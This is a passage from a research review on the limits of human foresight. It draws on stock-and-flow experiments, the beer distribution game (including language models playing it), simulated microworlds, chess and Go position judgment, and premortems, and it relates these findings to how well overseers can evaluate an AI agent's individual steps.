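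One objection is that people understand accumulation but find the question confusing or unfamiliar. Cronin and colleagues tried several changes that should have helped if this were true. The table gives the percentage of people who correctly said when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. Different rows used different groups of students, so only results in the same row are comparable.

| Change to the task | With the change | Without it |
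|---|---|---|
| Bar graph instead of line graph | 69 / 55 | 52 / 41 |
| Table of numbers instead of line graph | 54 / 45 | 52 / 41 |
| Water in a bathtub instead of people in a store | 23 / 31 | 22 / 17 |
| Permission to leave up to an hour early if right | 16 / 13 | 19 / 22 |
| An easier exercise on accumulation first | 27 / 38 | 8 / 16 |

Bar graphs and the easier exercise may have helped somewhat, though either difference could be due to chance. The bathtub comparison is weak evidence against the objection. Only 13 people did the bathtub version and 18 the store version, so a real benefit from familiarity could easily have gone unnoticed.

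The easier exercise also suggests that many people had trouble with accumulation itself. A store started empty, and each minute ten people entered and five left. Students had to write down how many people were inside after each of five minutes. Nearly half got it wrong, mostly by writing 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Only 53 percent of those who got it right then knew when the store in the main task was fullest.

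Telling students that an answer was wrong helped little at first. Of those who failed to identify the fullest minute on the first try, 15 percent got it on the second. After six tries about 81 percent had succeeded, but the rest did not succeed within the hour available.

Other studies partly support the objection. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, an experiment with 400 people, reproduced the failure but found that several factors could influence the answers, including whether people also had to answer an analytical question. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) used a more complex task and found that people did better with graphs than with tables. They could name the features that made the task difficult but could not cope with them in either format. Presentation therefore explains part of the failure, but probably not most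 of it.

### One small rise in demand for beer

A person filling a bath can tell when to stop by watching the water. Watching works less well when actions take effect late, as in the beer distribution game, a board game long used to teach management students. Sterman (1987) used the game as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*.

Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, they use their stock to fill the orders they receive, then decide how much to order from the next player up the chain or, in the factory's case, how much to brew. Beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case owed to a customer. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

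Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week five until the end of the game. The retailer has to order the extra four cases and replace the stock that ran down in the meantime, so the wholesaler sees a larger rise in demand than the retailer did. The wholesaler may then take this rise to be permanent and pass on an even larger one.

Sterman analysed the 11 games with the most reliable records. Their 44 players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives.

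| | Highest weekly order (cases) | Lowest stock (minus means beer owed) | Highest stock | Average cost | Cost with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | −25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | −46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | −45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | −23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

Teams ran out of beer, ordered far too much, and were then stuck with it. Their average total cost was $2,028, compared with $204 under the good rule, which has the form

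order = expected demand + k × (target − stock − b × beer on the way)

Here k is the share of any shortage that a player tries to make up each week, and b is the share of the beer on the way that the player takes into account. With values fitted to each player, the same formula explained 71 percent of the variation in orders. The best value of b was 1, but the players' average was 0.34, as if they ignored about two-thirds of the beer they had already ordered. Sterman compares this to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet.

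The resulting error grows with the delay. Someone who is 10 cases short and orders 10 cases every week until the first delivery arrives will have ordered 30 cases if the delay is three weeks and 60 if it is six.

The comparison with the good rule is a little unfair to the players, because Sterman found its best settings by simulating this same game, including the rise in demand. But some players did well without that advantage. One factory player faced orders that climbed to 50 cases a week, took full account of the beer in production, and let output swing less than the orders did. Another ignored the beer in production. That player's orders peaked at 50 cases, though the distributor never asked for more than about 20, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock.

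Afterwards, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a steep rise and a collapse, peaking at between 12 and 40 cases. The players had caused the swing themselves but blamed the customers, and many thought they needed better forecasts of demand. Players who believed this could play many times without learning to account for beer they had ordered but not yet received.

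Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether players were just reacting sensibly to a surprise. They told everyone in advance how demand would vary and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders, but the swings still appeared. Some players may have had a good reason to order extra, though, if they expected their partners to panic and run out.

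### Stronger feedback and longer delays

The beer game combines delays, feedback and three unpredictable partners, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes to the errors. A better test keeps the task the same and changes one feature at a time. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had people control a stock on a computer. Their actions changed both the stock and the disturbance they were trying to correct, as if restocking a shop's shelves also changed how many customers came in. People did worse when this side effect was stronger, whether it reinforced or counteracted their direct effect on the stock. Diehl could not show that a longer delay made any difference.

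*Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) again varied the length of delays and the strength of feedback. This time people did worse with longer delays as well as with stronger feedback. This is the most direct evidence that foresight declines with complexity, because the basic task did not change.

Even a perfect player might have higher costs in a harder version of a game, so higher costs alone don't prove worse judgment. *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* deals with this by comparing people's results with what they could have achieved. Participants repeatedly launched a new product in a simulated market. They did poorly overall and much worse when feedback was strong, and practice did not reduce the harm from strong feedback.

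These experiments establish the direction of the effect but not a general rate. Doubling the strength of feedback in a stockroom has no obvious equivalent in a market or a computer program, so nobody can use the results to say how much accuracy an overseer would lose on a particular task.

### Exponential growth

Exponential growth is what happens when a stock feeds its own inflow at a constant rate. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and the number rises by 26 percent a day. After t days it will be

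1,000 × 1.26^t

Suppose there are 1,000 cases of a disease today and the number grows by 26 percent a day. Tomorrow there will be 1,260 cases. Someone who expects another 260 every day will be right about tomorrow, but their forecast for a week from now will be 2,820 cases, 44 percent below the actual number of about 5,000. Their forecast for 30 days from now will be 8,800, less than a hundredth of the actual number of about a million.

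In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series of numbers by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Errors were larger for faster growth, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

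*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports the same bias early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans surveyed in March 2020 tended to think that cases were growing linearly. Instructions to avoid this mistake did help in this case. People who received them gave higher estimates of the growth and were more willing to support social distancing.

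People's estimates also depend a good deal on wording. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele asked people to estimate the benefits of slowing an epidemic. Most people drastically underestimated the number of cases avoided. They did better when growth was described by its doubling time (three days, in the example above) instead of a daily percentage. When the question was how much time slowing the epidemic would gain, the median answer was correct.

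In a real epidemic, growth of 26 percent a day can't last, because frightened people stay at home and the disease eventually runs out of people to infect. Someone who predicts fewer cases than the exponential formula gives may therefore be showing this bias, or may have made a sound guess about behaviour. Experiments with a fixed growth rate remove this ambiguity, but they can't show how well people foresee when growth will stop.

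### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles in the beer game to AI language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models had roughly twice the students' costs. Without special help, newer models that reason before answering had lower costs than the students, by 33 percent for GPT-5 mini and 77 percent for a small model called Qwen-3 4B.

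Costs differed widely between games. In 30 games with identical demand and instructions, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst game. The models' orders varied most at the factory end of the chain, and the variation grew over the weeks.

If this variation were only noise in individual answers, averaging should have reduced it. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the games still differed about as much. They conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, since the models overreacted to shortages and neglected beer on the way, as Sterman's players did. Telling the models how much beer was on the way helped little and often made the swings worse.

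A spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 percent. Where the researchers could train a model, reliability improved most when they based its reward on the costs of the whole supply chain. This outcome reward let the model learn from the effects of its orders without anyone having to predict them.

The models may have had an advantage over the students, because books and articles have explained the winning strategy for decades and were probably in the training data. But the models were small and much weaker than the best of late 2026, so current systems may not make the same mistake of ignoring beer that is already on the way.

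## How people manage simulated systems with many interacting parts

The beer game has one product and four players, while a town or a farming district has far more parts. Researchers can't risk damaging real towns or districts to study where people's foresight fails, so since the 1970s psychologists have used microworlds. These are computer simulations that a person steers through a series of decisions, seeing some of the results of each decision before making the next. The person has to discover how the variables affect each other, and some variables change even if the person does nothing.

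### A small town and a tribe of herders

The best-known microworld is Lohhausen, a simulated small town with more than 2,000 variables, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues used in early studies. According to *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017), students spent ten hours playing the mayor for ten simulated years. Intelligence test scores did not predict who would govern well. Successful mayors tended to stay calm and switch easily between analysing details and looking at the whole town.

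*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes a smaller microworld called Moro. The player is an aid worker who has a loan and 20 simulated years to improve the lives of about 500 semi-nomadic herders in the Sahel. The simulation has 65 variables, and the player can ask about 45 of them. It allows 25 different actions, such as drilling wells or buying cattle, but players get no list and have to think of the actions themselves. The players included 114 German and American students, who worked alone, and groups of managers on training courses.

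One group began with the two most obvious problems, a lack of water and the tsetse flies that infected the cattle. They drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. The herd grew, as they had hoped, but then it ate all the grass and destroyed the vegetation, which could not recover.

Such disasters develop slowly. Suppose a herd of 2,000 cattle grows by 8 percent a year on pasture that can feed 3,500. The herd will pass that limit only in the eighth year, and until then the wells will look like a success.

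### Dörner's list of errors

Dörner and Güss also watched people run a simulated chocolate company and fight simulated forest fires, and they listed 24 errors. One is overlooking side effects, as the well-drillers did. Another is dealing with one problem at a time, as when a player concentrated on a single fire while two other fires spread towards nearby cities.

Some players assumed that current conditions would continue. One Moro group calculated that a herd of 1,000 cattle growing by 25 percent a year would add 250 animals, more than the 150 the tribe slaughtered, so it sold the rest of its cattle. But a herd of young cattle produces no calves at first, disease killed some animals, and the growing population ate more meat. The tribe needed about 2,800 cattle, so the group had to spend a lot of money buying more.

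Players also sometimes overreacted. When milk chocolate sales fell slightly, one group wanted to stop making it, although the fall may have been ordinary variation.

Another Moro group was keeping the fly population down with insecticide, but stopped spraying because the count had still risen from 30,000 to 30,500 and the insecticide seemed useless. The fly population then grew, with catastrophic results for the cattle. The group had compared the count with the previous year's instead of with what it would have been without spraying.

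Dörner and Güss think that many errors come from a wish to feel competent, but they inferred this from watching people and did not test it. Their list of errors includes both acting without enough analysis and analysing for too long (some groups took half of a three-hour session to make their first decision). Because the list includes opposite errors, a failure is easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict. The examples show that intelligent adults make these errors, but Dörner and Güss don't report how common each error was or how much it worsened results.

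### Fires that spread while help is on the way

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delays with a simpler microworld called NEWFIRE. The player is a fire chief with eight fire-fighting units and a map of 324 forest squares. A fire keeps spreading while the units travel, so the player has to send enough units to fight the fire at the size it will be when they arrive.

Players can watch the delay caused by travel time on the map, but they have to infer two other delays, dead time (a lag before an order has any effect) and late reports (which give an outdated picture of events). Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, report that in earlier experiments people quickly learned to cope with travel time by sending many units at once, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer (1989) notes in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic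 Systems* that operators in some industrial plants may not see the effects of an action for hours.

Sending many units quickly doesn't require much foresight, so Brehmer and Nählinder tested whether players could match the number of units they sent to the number each fire needed. Ten students sent an average of 3.2 units to fires near the base, which needed one, and 4.2 to distant fires, which needed four. The students had also made the task easier by moving nearly all their units to new positions before any fire started.

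In a second experiment, 40 other students had to wait for a fire before moving any units. In the first ten seconds of a fire, they sent as many units to near fires as to distant ones. With practice, the number rose from 1.6 to 2.5, the average of the one and four units that the two kinds of fire needed. Their response had become right on average, but it still didn't distinguish between near and distant fires. The players who lost the least forest sent more units to both kinds of fire but were no better at telling them apart.

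These students lost their base in 11 percent of the games, compared with less than 1 percent in the first experiment. The ban on moving early probably explains much of the difference, though the second game also ran twice as fast and the instructions stressed keeping costs down. Players seem to have done better by keeping spare fire engines ready for any fire than by predicting how each one would grow. An overseer who scores a single action in advance has no comparable reserve.

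### Adding links and side effects

As with the beer game, it is hard to tell which feature of a large microworld causes the trouble, so Joachim Funke built small systems from exact equations. In one of them, from Funke (2001), *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, the player sets two inputs, A and B, which affect two outputs, Y and Z:

next Y = 2A

next Z = 3A − 2B + 0.5Y + 0.9Z

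Suppose every variable starts at zero, and the player sets A to 10 for one round and then back to 0. After the first round, Y is 20 and Z is 30. After the second, Y is 0 again but Z rises to 37, because it keeps 90 percent of its own value and gains 10 from Y's previous value. A player who missed the link from Y to Z would expect 27.

In *Dealing with Dynamic Systems*, Funke used a similar system and varied how many outputs change by themselves, as Z does here, and how many side effects outputs have on one another. The cover story was about creatures on a distant planet, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. People explored the system and then tried to reach and hold set targets. The table shows their average distance from the targets on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better.

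| Feature varied | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that change by themselves | 3.86 | 3.70 | 5.18 |
| Side effects between outputs | 2.39 | 2.86 | 4.72 |

One self-changing output or one side effect made little difference, but people did worse with two of either. Each average comes from only eight people, and chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the first row about 6 percent of the time. The two systems in the "One" column were also identical, yet people scored 3.70 in one experiment and 2.86 in the other, which had slightly different rules. The table is therefore decent evidence that people do worse with two of either, but it is a poor guide to how much worse.

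In *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, Beckmann and Goode (2017) tested whether the number of parts in a system matters in itself. They had 294 students each control one of four systems.

| System | Inputs and outputs | Links | Control compared with system II |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 and 3 | 3 | Much better |
| II | 3 and 3 | 6 | – |
| III | 6 and 6 | 12 | About the same |
| IV | 3 and 3 | 7 | Slightly better |

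Doubling the variables and the links made no clear difference. Beckmann and Goode suggest that the difficulty depends on how many inputs affect the same output, since a player has to consider those together. For example, going from three taps that each fill their own bucket to six would add little difficulty, but having the three taps all feed the same two buckets would add more. System IV doesn't fit this explanation, because its extra link increased the number of inputs affecting one output and students still did slightly better.

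The comparison also leaves out part of the effect of complexity, because Beckmann and Goode adjusted for how well each student understood the system, and students generally learned less about the more complex ones. Two of the three groups within each condition also had a full or partial diagram of the links on screen, which real systems rarely provide. An older review of 24 possible influences on performance, *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, found that those related to task complexity mostly had significant effects.

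People can also understand a system better but control it less well. In another of Funke's experiments, 16 students operated the system while 16 others only saw the results of their moves. The watchers learned more about the links but were worse at reaching the targets. Students who had to predict each next state also learned more about the links. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction for AI systems, attributing their failures more to poor monitoring and correction of their steps than to weak reasoning. This is an interpretation of existing methods, not an experimental result.

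### Unclear goals and unreliable scores

A low score in a microworld does not always mean poor foresight. Moro players are told to "improve living conditions", and one who keeps the tribe small and safe may have a different goal from one who lets it grow. Funke points out that nobody knows the best possible strategy for many large microworlds, so researchers can't say how far a player fell short of it. He also complained that ten years of research had produced few replications and hardly any stable findings, apart from a general breakdown when people had too much information to handle. Dörner and Funke describe this breakdown as an "emergency reaction", in which people reflect less, act faster, take more risks and test their ideas less.

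Small systems are easier to score, and MicroDYN, a widely used testing approach, uses them. *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective* describes a version with 12 scenarios, such as choosing food for a sick cat, each with at most three inputs and three outputs. In *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, six MicroDYN scenarios had a reliability of 0.70, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent scores. This is good enough to compare groups, but individual scores are still very noisy.

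A drawback of very small simulated systems is that people can work them out by changing one input at a time. *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms* notes that this method fails in Tailorshop, a simulated shirt business, because there are too many variables to test in the time available. Dörner and Funke object that very small systems lack the overload and hidden information that make complex problems difficult.

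Unreliable scores may also explain why intelligence did not predict success in Lohhausen. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at governing is 0.6, the intelligence test is perfectly reliable, and the game score has a reliability of 0.25. Researchers would then expect to see a correlation of only 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3, which is easy to miss in a small sample. Funke called the evidence on intelligence ambiguous. But some microworlds seem to measure something beyond general intelligence. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* reports that scores in a forestry simulation with 85 variables helped predict success at work and in education even after controlling for general intelligence.

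### Practice and expertise

Most of these results come from beginners. Moro players typically had about ten minutes to learn the task, and might have avoided the overgrazing in a second game. But first attempts often matter most, because someone drilling wells in a real district can't start over once the grass is gone.

Practice helps, but its benefits are limited. In the first NEWFIRE experiment, players improved after the first seven fires but showed no clear further gain over the remaining 21. In the second, players learned to send more units but never learned to distinguish the two kinds of fire. Dörner and Funke cite an experiment in which training helped people learn how a system worked but not how to use that knowledge. Specific feedback can improve performance, but delayed feedback is harder to use because people have to remember which of their earlier actions may have caused a result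 (discussed in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*).

Experience in the relevant field seems to help more. *Improving Dynamic Decision Making* compared small-business owners with students in the chocolate company simulation, and the owners used the most successful strategies. If they did so because they knew about business, which is possible, their advantage would not carry over to managing a simulated forest fire.

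Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Funke asked students how they thought various measures would affect pollution from used oil, then built one version of a system that matched their expectations and another in which some of the effects were reversed. Both versions had the same number of variables and links, but people's average control error was 4.10 in the first and 8.28 in the second, again on a logarithmic scale.

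## How well chess and Go players judge a position

In chess and Go, researchers can usually tell how good a single decision was, because a computer can evaluate it almost exactly or, in simple endgames, perfectly. Players have to judge a move long before the game ends, much as an overseer has to score one step of an agent's work. Researchers can't score a mayor's individual decisions this way in a simulated town like Lohhausen, because nobody knows the best way to govern it.

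Engines give nearly exact answers by searching many moves ahead and assigning each possible move a value. The best engines are far stronger than any human, but their values are still estimates. Tablebases give perfect answers for chess positions with only a few pieces left. They list the result of every such position, assuming best play by both sides. Programmers build them by working backwards from positions where the game is over.

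Even knowing a move's exact result under perfect play can miss part of its value. Two moves may both lead to a draw with best play, although one sets a trap that most opponents would fall into. The value of an agent's action likewise depends on what that agent will do next, which may differ from perfect play.

Judging is also easier in board games than in most work. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and strong players have had years of practice with games that end within hours. An overseer may have to judge a step whose effects depend on code nobody has looked at, and may not learn for months whether the judgment was right. But an overseer doesn't normally face an opponent trying to make the problem harder.

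### Patterns, search and attention

Players judge positions partly by recognising familiar patterns and partly by search, which means imagining sequences of moves and judging where they lead. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that players at every level examined only a few of the possible moves, and that the best players quickly focused on good ones. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether expertise comes mostly from patterns or from search, and Gobet and Waters (2023) still treat the question as open in *Searching for answers*.

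In *Counting backward during chess move choice*, Holding (1989) tried to disrupt players' search by making them count backwards in threes. Sixteen club players had three minutes to analyse each of four positions, and they counted during two of them. Counting made them look less far ahead and consider fewer moves, and it halved their average score for move quality. Two players with expert ratings gave away their queens. Holding concluded that players choose moves mainly by search, because recognising a pattern should be almost automatic and so counting should barely affect it. But counting may also have made players miss things they would normally notice at a glance.

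In half of the trials, players had to play out on the board each move they analysed. In these trials they searched slightly deeper but along fewer branches, and their choices did not clearly improve. With only 16 players, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Holding also summarises earlier experiments on imagined moves. In 1985, he and Pfau found that higher-rated players were consistently better at anticipating the consequences of a projected line of play. In a later experiment, stronger players' predictions improved as they moved through a tree of possible moves, but weaker players' predictions did not. Getting closer to the outcome therefore seems to have helped the weaker players little.

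*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game to measure how far ahead people look. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by its features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches ahead from the most promising moves. It also leaves out some features at random to mimic lapses of attention.

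Thirty people played for five sessions, and their average rating rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of those points to overlooking less and 36 to planning further ahead. The players did not get better at judging how much each feature was worth. The 1,000 mobile game users in another dataset did improve at this, but they had started out worse.

Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Most people's choices fitted a depth of four to six moves, counting both players', but a version of the model that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower figures. Depth still increases with practice in that version.

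When other players had 20 seconds per move instead of five, they planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features.

### Judging a position in five seconds

An overseer has to state how good a position is, and most chess research only records which move a player chose. An exception is *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), which tested 63 strong players, including eight with Elo ratings above 2700. (Elo ratings are based on past results. Most amateurs are between 1000 and 2000, and a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to win about 91 percent of the points.)

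The players saw each of 56 positions for five seconds and judged it on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Chassy and colleagues compared the answers with an engine's. They had chosen eight positions for each step of the scale, so someone who always answered "equal" would have been wrong by 12/7, or 1.71 steps, on average. That gives a baseline for the players' errors:

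| Players | Elo rating | Average error (steps) | Improvement on always answering "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 1.52 | 11% |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 1.39 | 19% |
| World-class players | 2600 or more | 1.17 | 32% |

Differences in rating explained 44 percent of the variation in error between players, so expertise helped. But candidate masters, who are much better than most chess players, did little better at a glance than someone who hadn't looked at the board.

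The players judged more complex positions less accurately. Their average error was 1.31 steps in positions with about 16 pieces and 1.50 in positions with about 25. Their advantage over the same baseline fell from nearly a quarter to an eighth.

Errors were also larger when one side was winning easily. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts have little reason to study lopsided positions, because players usually resign them. Caution could also make these errors larger, since people who are unsure tend to answer near the middle of a scale, which puts them furthest off when the correct answer is near one end.

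An overseer would normally have longer than five seconds. In an earlier study that Chassy and colleagues cite, players who could think for five minutes improved on their first choice of move in complex positions. There is less evidence about slower judgments of a whole position. Holding's players judged positions after their three-minute analyses, and those with higher ratings were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.61 between rating and error. However, error was measured against a point-counting method from a chess book, and the best player's rating was only 2141.

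### Average loss per move

Researchers have far more data on the moves players choose. They take the engine's value for the best available move, subtract its value for the move the player chose, and average the difference over many moves. Guid and Bratko did this for world championship matches, using the engine Crafty. According to ChessBase's *Computers choose*, Vladimir Kramnik lost an average of 0.122 pawns per move in his 2006 match against Veselin Topalov, who lost 0.133. The record low was 0.090, set by Kramnik in 2000.

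Crafty was rated lower than many of the champions it assessed, a problem that Guid, Perez and Bratko later examined. In ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko argue that an engine gets stronger as it searches deeper, so if the ranking of the players stays the same at every depth, a stronger engine would probably produce it too. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but not of the size of the losses, because a weak engine will count some good moves as mistakes. Guid and Bratko also had to allow for style, since calm players reach fewer positions in which a serious mistake is likely.

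Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, found that the quality of players' moves rises smoothly with their Elo rating. In a later draft, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan estimates the average loss on a standard set of positions at 0.088 for players with a rating of 2200 and 0.057 for those with 2700. (The same mistake counts for less on his scale when one side is already well ahead.)

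Regan estimates that a game contains about 30 important decisions, so a gap of 0.031 per decision adds up to roughly 0.9 over a game. By the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points higher can expect to score about 95 percent. Very small differences in judgment on each move can therefore decide nearly every game.

A low average loss doesn't prove that a player evaluates positions accurately. A player who overrates every position by two pawns will choose the same moves as one without this bias. Such a bias in an overseer could still matter if training compared scores from different situations and the bias was larger in some than in others.

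### Errors in solved endgames

Chess tablebases give the result of perfect play from every position they cover, so they leave no doubt about the right answer. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used one that covers every position with up to six pieces. They counted a move as an error if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million moves by amateurs on a chess website and 880,000 by the world's best players in tournaments.

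They measured the difficulty of a position by β, the share of legal moves that are errors. A simple formula described the results fairly well:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given sound move than a given error. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If half the legal moves are errors, the formula gives an error rate of 6 percent for the amateurs and 1 percent for the top players. If nine in ten are errors, the rates rise to 38 and 8 percent.

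Difficulty mattered so much that players rated 2700 erred more often in positions where 90 percent of the possible moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did where 30 percent were. Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict errors in the amateur games, using a sample in which half the moves were errors. Predictions based on the difficulty of the position were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for predictions based on the players' ratings and 53 percent for those based on the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not make the predictions more accurate.

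Skill still matters. How well a factor predicts errors depends on how much it varies in the data, and difficulty ranged from positions with one possible error to positions with only one sound move. When Anderson and colleagues held difficulty constant by examining 25 common positions one at a time, the player's rating alone predicted errors with 62 percent accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players made more errors than weaker ones, for no obvious reason.

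The result for time is also limited, because each player had only three minutes for the whole game, so it can't show what an extra hour would do. Error rates were almost flat until the last ten seconds, then rose steeply. Players who spent longer on a move made more errors, even in the same position, probably because people who don't know what to do take longer to decide. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, likewise link thinking time to how much a player could gain from more thought.

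People have some ability to predict where others will make mistakes. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions from real games, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and had to choose the one in which White had made a mistake. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the model. But the model used β, which could come only from a tablebase. In ordinary work, someone who could list which of the available actions were errors would not need to predict mistakes.

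### Good moves that look bad

The share of wrong moves is a poor measure of how far ahead a player has to look. In *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, Biswas and Regan measured the depth required by having an engine analyse each position to every depth from one move to 19, counting both sides' moves. They gave a position a high difficulty score if the engine's values kept changing at the greater depths and its ranking of the best moves changed as depth increased. The table shows how often players chose the engine's top move. The first three columns cover slow games, with at least 90 minutes per player. The last covers a championship with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, where the average rating was 2611.

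| Difficulty | Rating 2200 | Rating 2600 | Rating 2700 | Fast games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 85% | 89% | 91% | 80% |
| 1 to 2 | 59% | 68% | 71% | 54% |
| 2 to 3 | 54% | 56% | 62% | 46% |
| 3 to 4 | 44% | 51% | 52% | 40% |
| 4 or more | 32% | 39% | 40% | 31% |

Players of every strength found the best move much less often when they had to look further ahead to see why it was best. More time helped at every level of difficulty but didn't remove the decline.

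Some of the decline may come from how it was measured. Biswas and Regan estimate the engine's rating at this depth as about 2650, below that of the best players in the table, so some of those players' apparent misses may have been the engine's mistakes. Missing the top move can also make almost no difference if the second-best is nearly as good.

Comparing equally good moves avoids this last problem. When the engine's deepest search gave two moves the same value, players chose the one it listed first 58 percent of the time and the other 42 percent. Biswas and Regan found that the first move had usually looked good from the start, while the second had more often looked worse in the shallower searches. People therefore seem to favour moves whose merits show early, though the two moves may also have differed in other ways.

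Move 37 is the most famous good move that looked bad, and Farquhar and colleagues use it as an example of what foresight rewards could miss. AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in March 2016, placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players conventionally thought that such a move gave the opponent too much territory. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaGo, later reported that the program had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move astonished professional commentators, and some first took it for a mistake. As the game went on, the stone turned out to be well placed. AlphaGo won, which doesn't prove the move was good, but experts soon came to admire it.

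One celebrated move can't show how often experts reject good ideas. Nor can the table, because players who missed the best move may never have considered it. An overseer's task is easier in this respect, because the agent has already proposed the action. Programmers recognised about twice as many call dependencies from a list as they had found on their own, and chess players might also accept many strong moves they would not have thought of. To find out, researchers would have to show players a mix of strong and weak surprising moves and ask them which are strong.

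### Learning from stronger engines

People's judgment of positions can improve when they have a better player to learn from. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a modern Go program would have chosen. The quality of the professionals' moves changed little for decades, then rose after programs overtook them in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

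Some of this improvement may come from memorization. A professional who has learned a program's usual opening moves will score better even if they judge unfamiliar positions no better than before.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers examined its internal workings to extract ideas that were rare in human play, and found positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions.

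Four players are too few to show how much of the gain came from the ideas and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. Still, even some of the world's best players apparently learned to see value in moves they had previously missed. Their teacher was already known to be stronger than they were, because playing strength can be shown by winning games.

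## Methods that try to improve foresight

Grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because they knew it was the stronger player. Most forecasters have no stronger forecaster to learn from, so psychologists have looked for ways to help people make better use of what they already know. Some of their experiments measure how many ideas people produce, others measure how confident people feel, and a few measure whether the predictions came true, which is the only direct test of foresight.

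### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team hears a plan and then assumes that the plan has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and they take turns reading out one reason each. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who described the method in 2007, thought it would bring out problems that people normally keep quiet about. In one premortem, a previously silent team member pointed out that software for planning air campaigns would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

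In a 1989 paper, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already occurred. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. But Klein cited the paper for the claim that this exercise makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a later paper about helping clinic patients to stop smoking, inflates the claim further, to a 30 percent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

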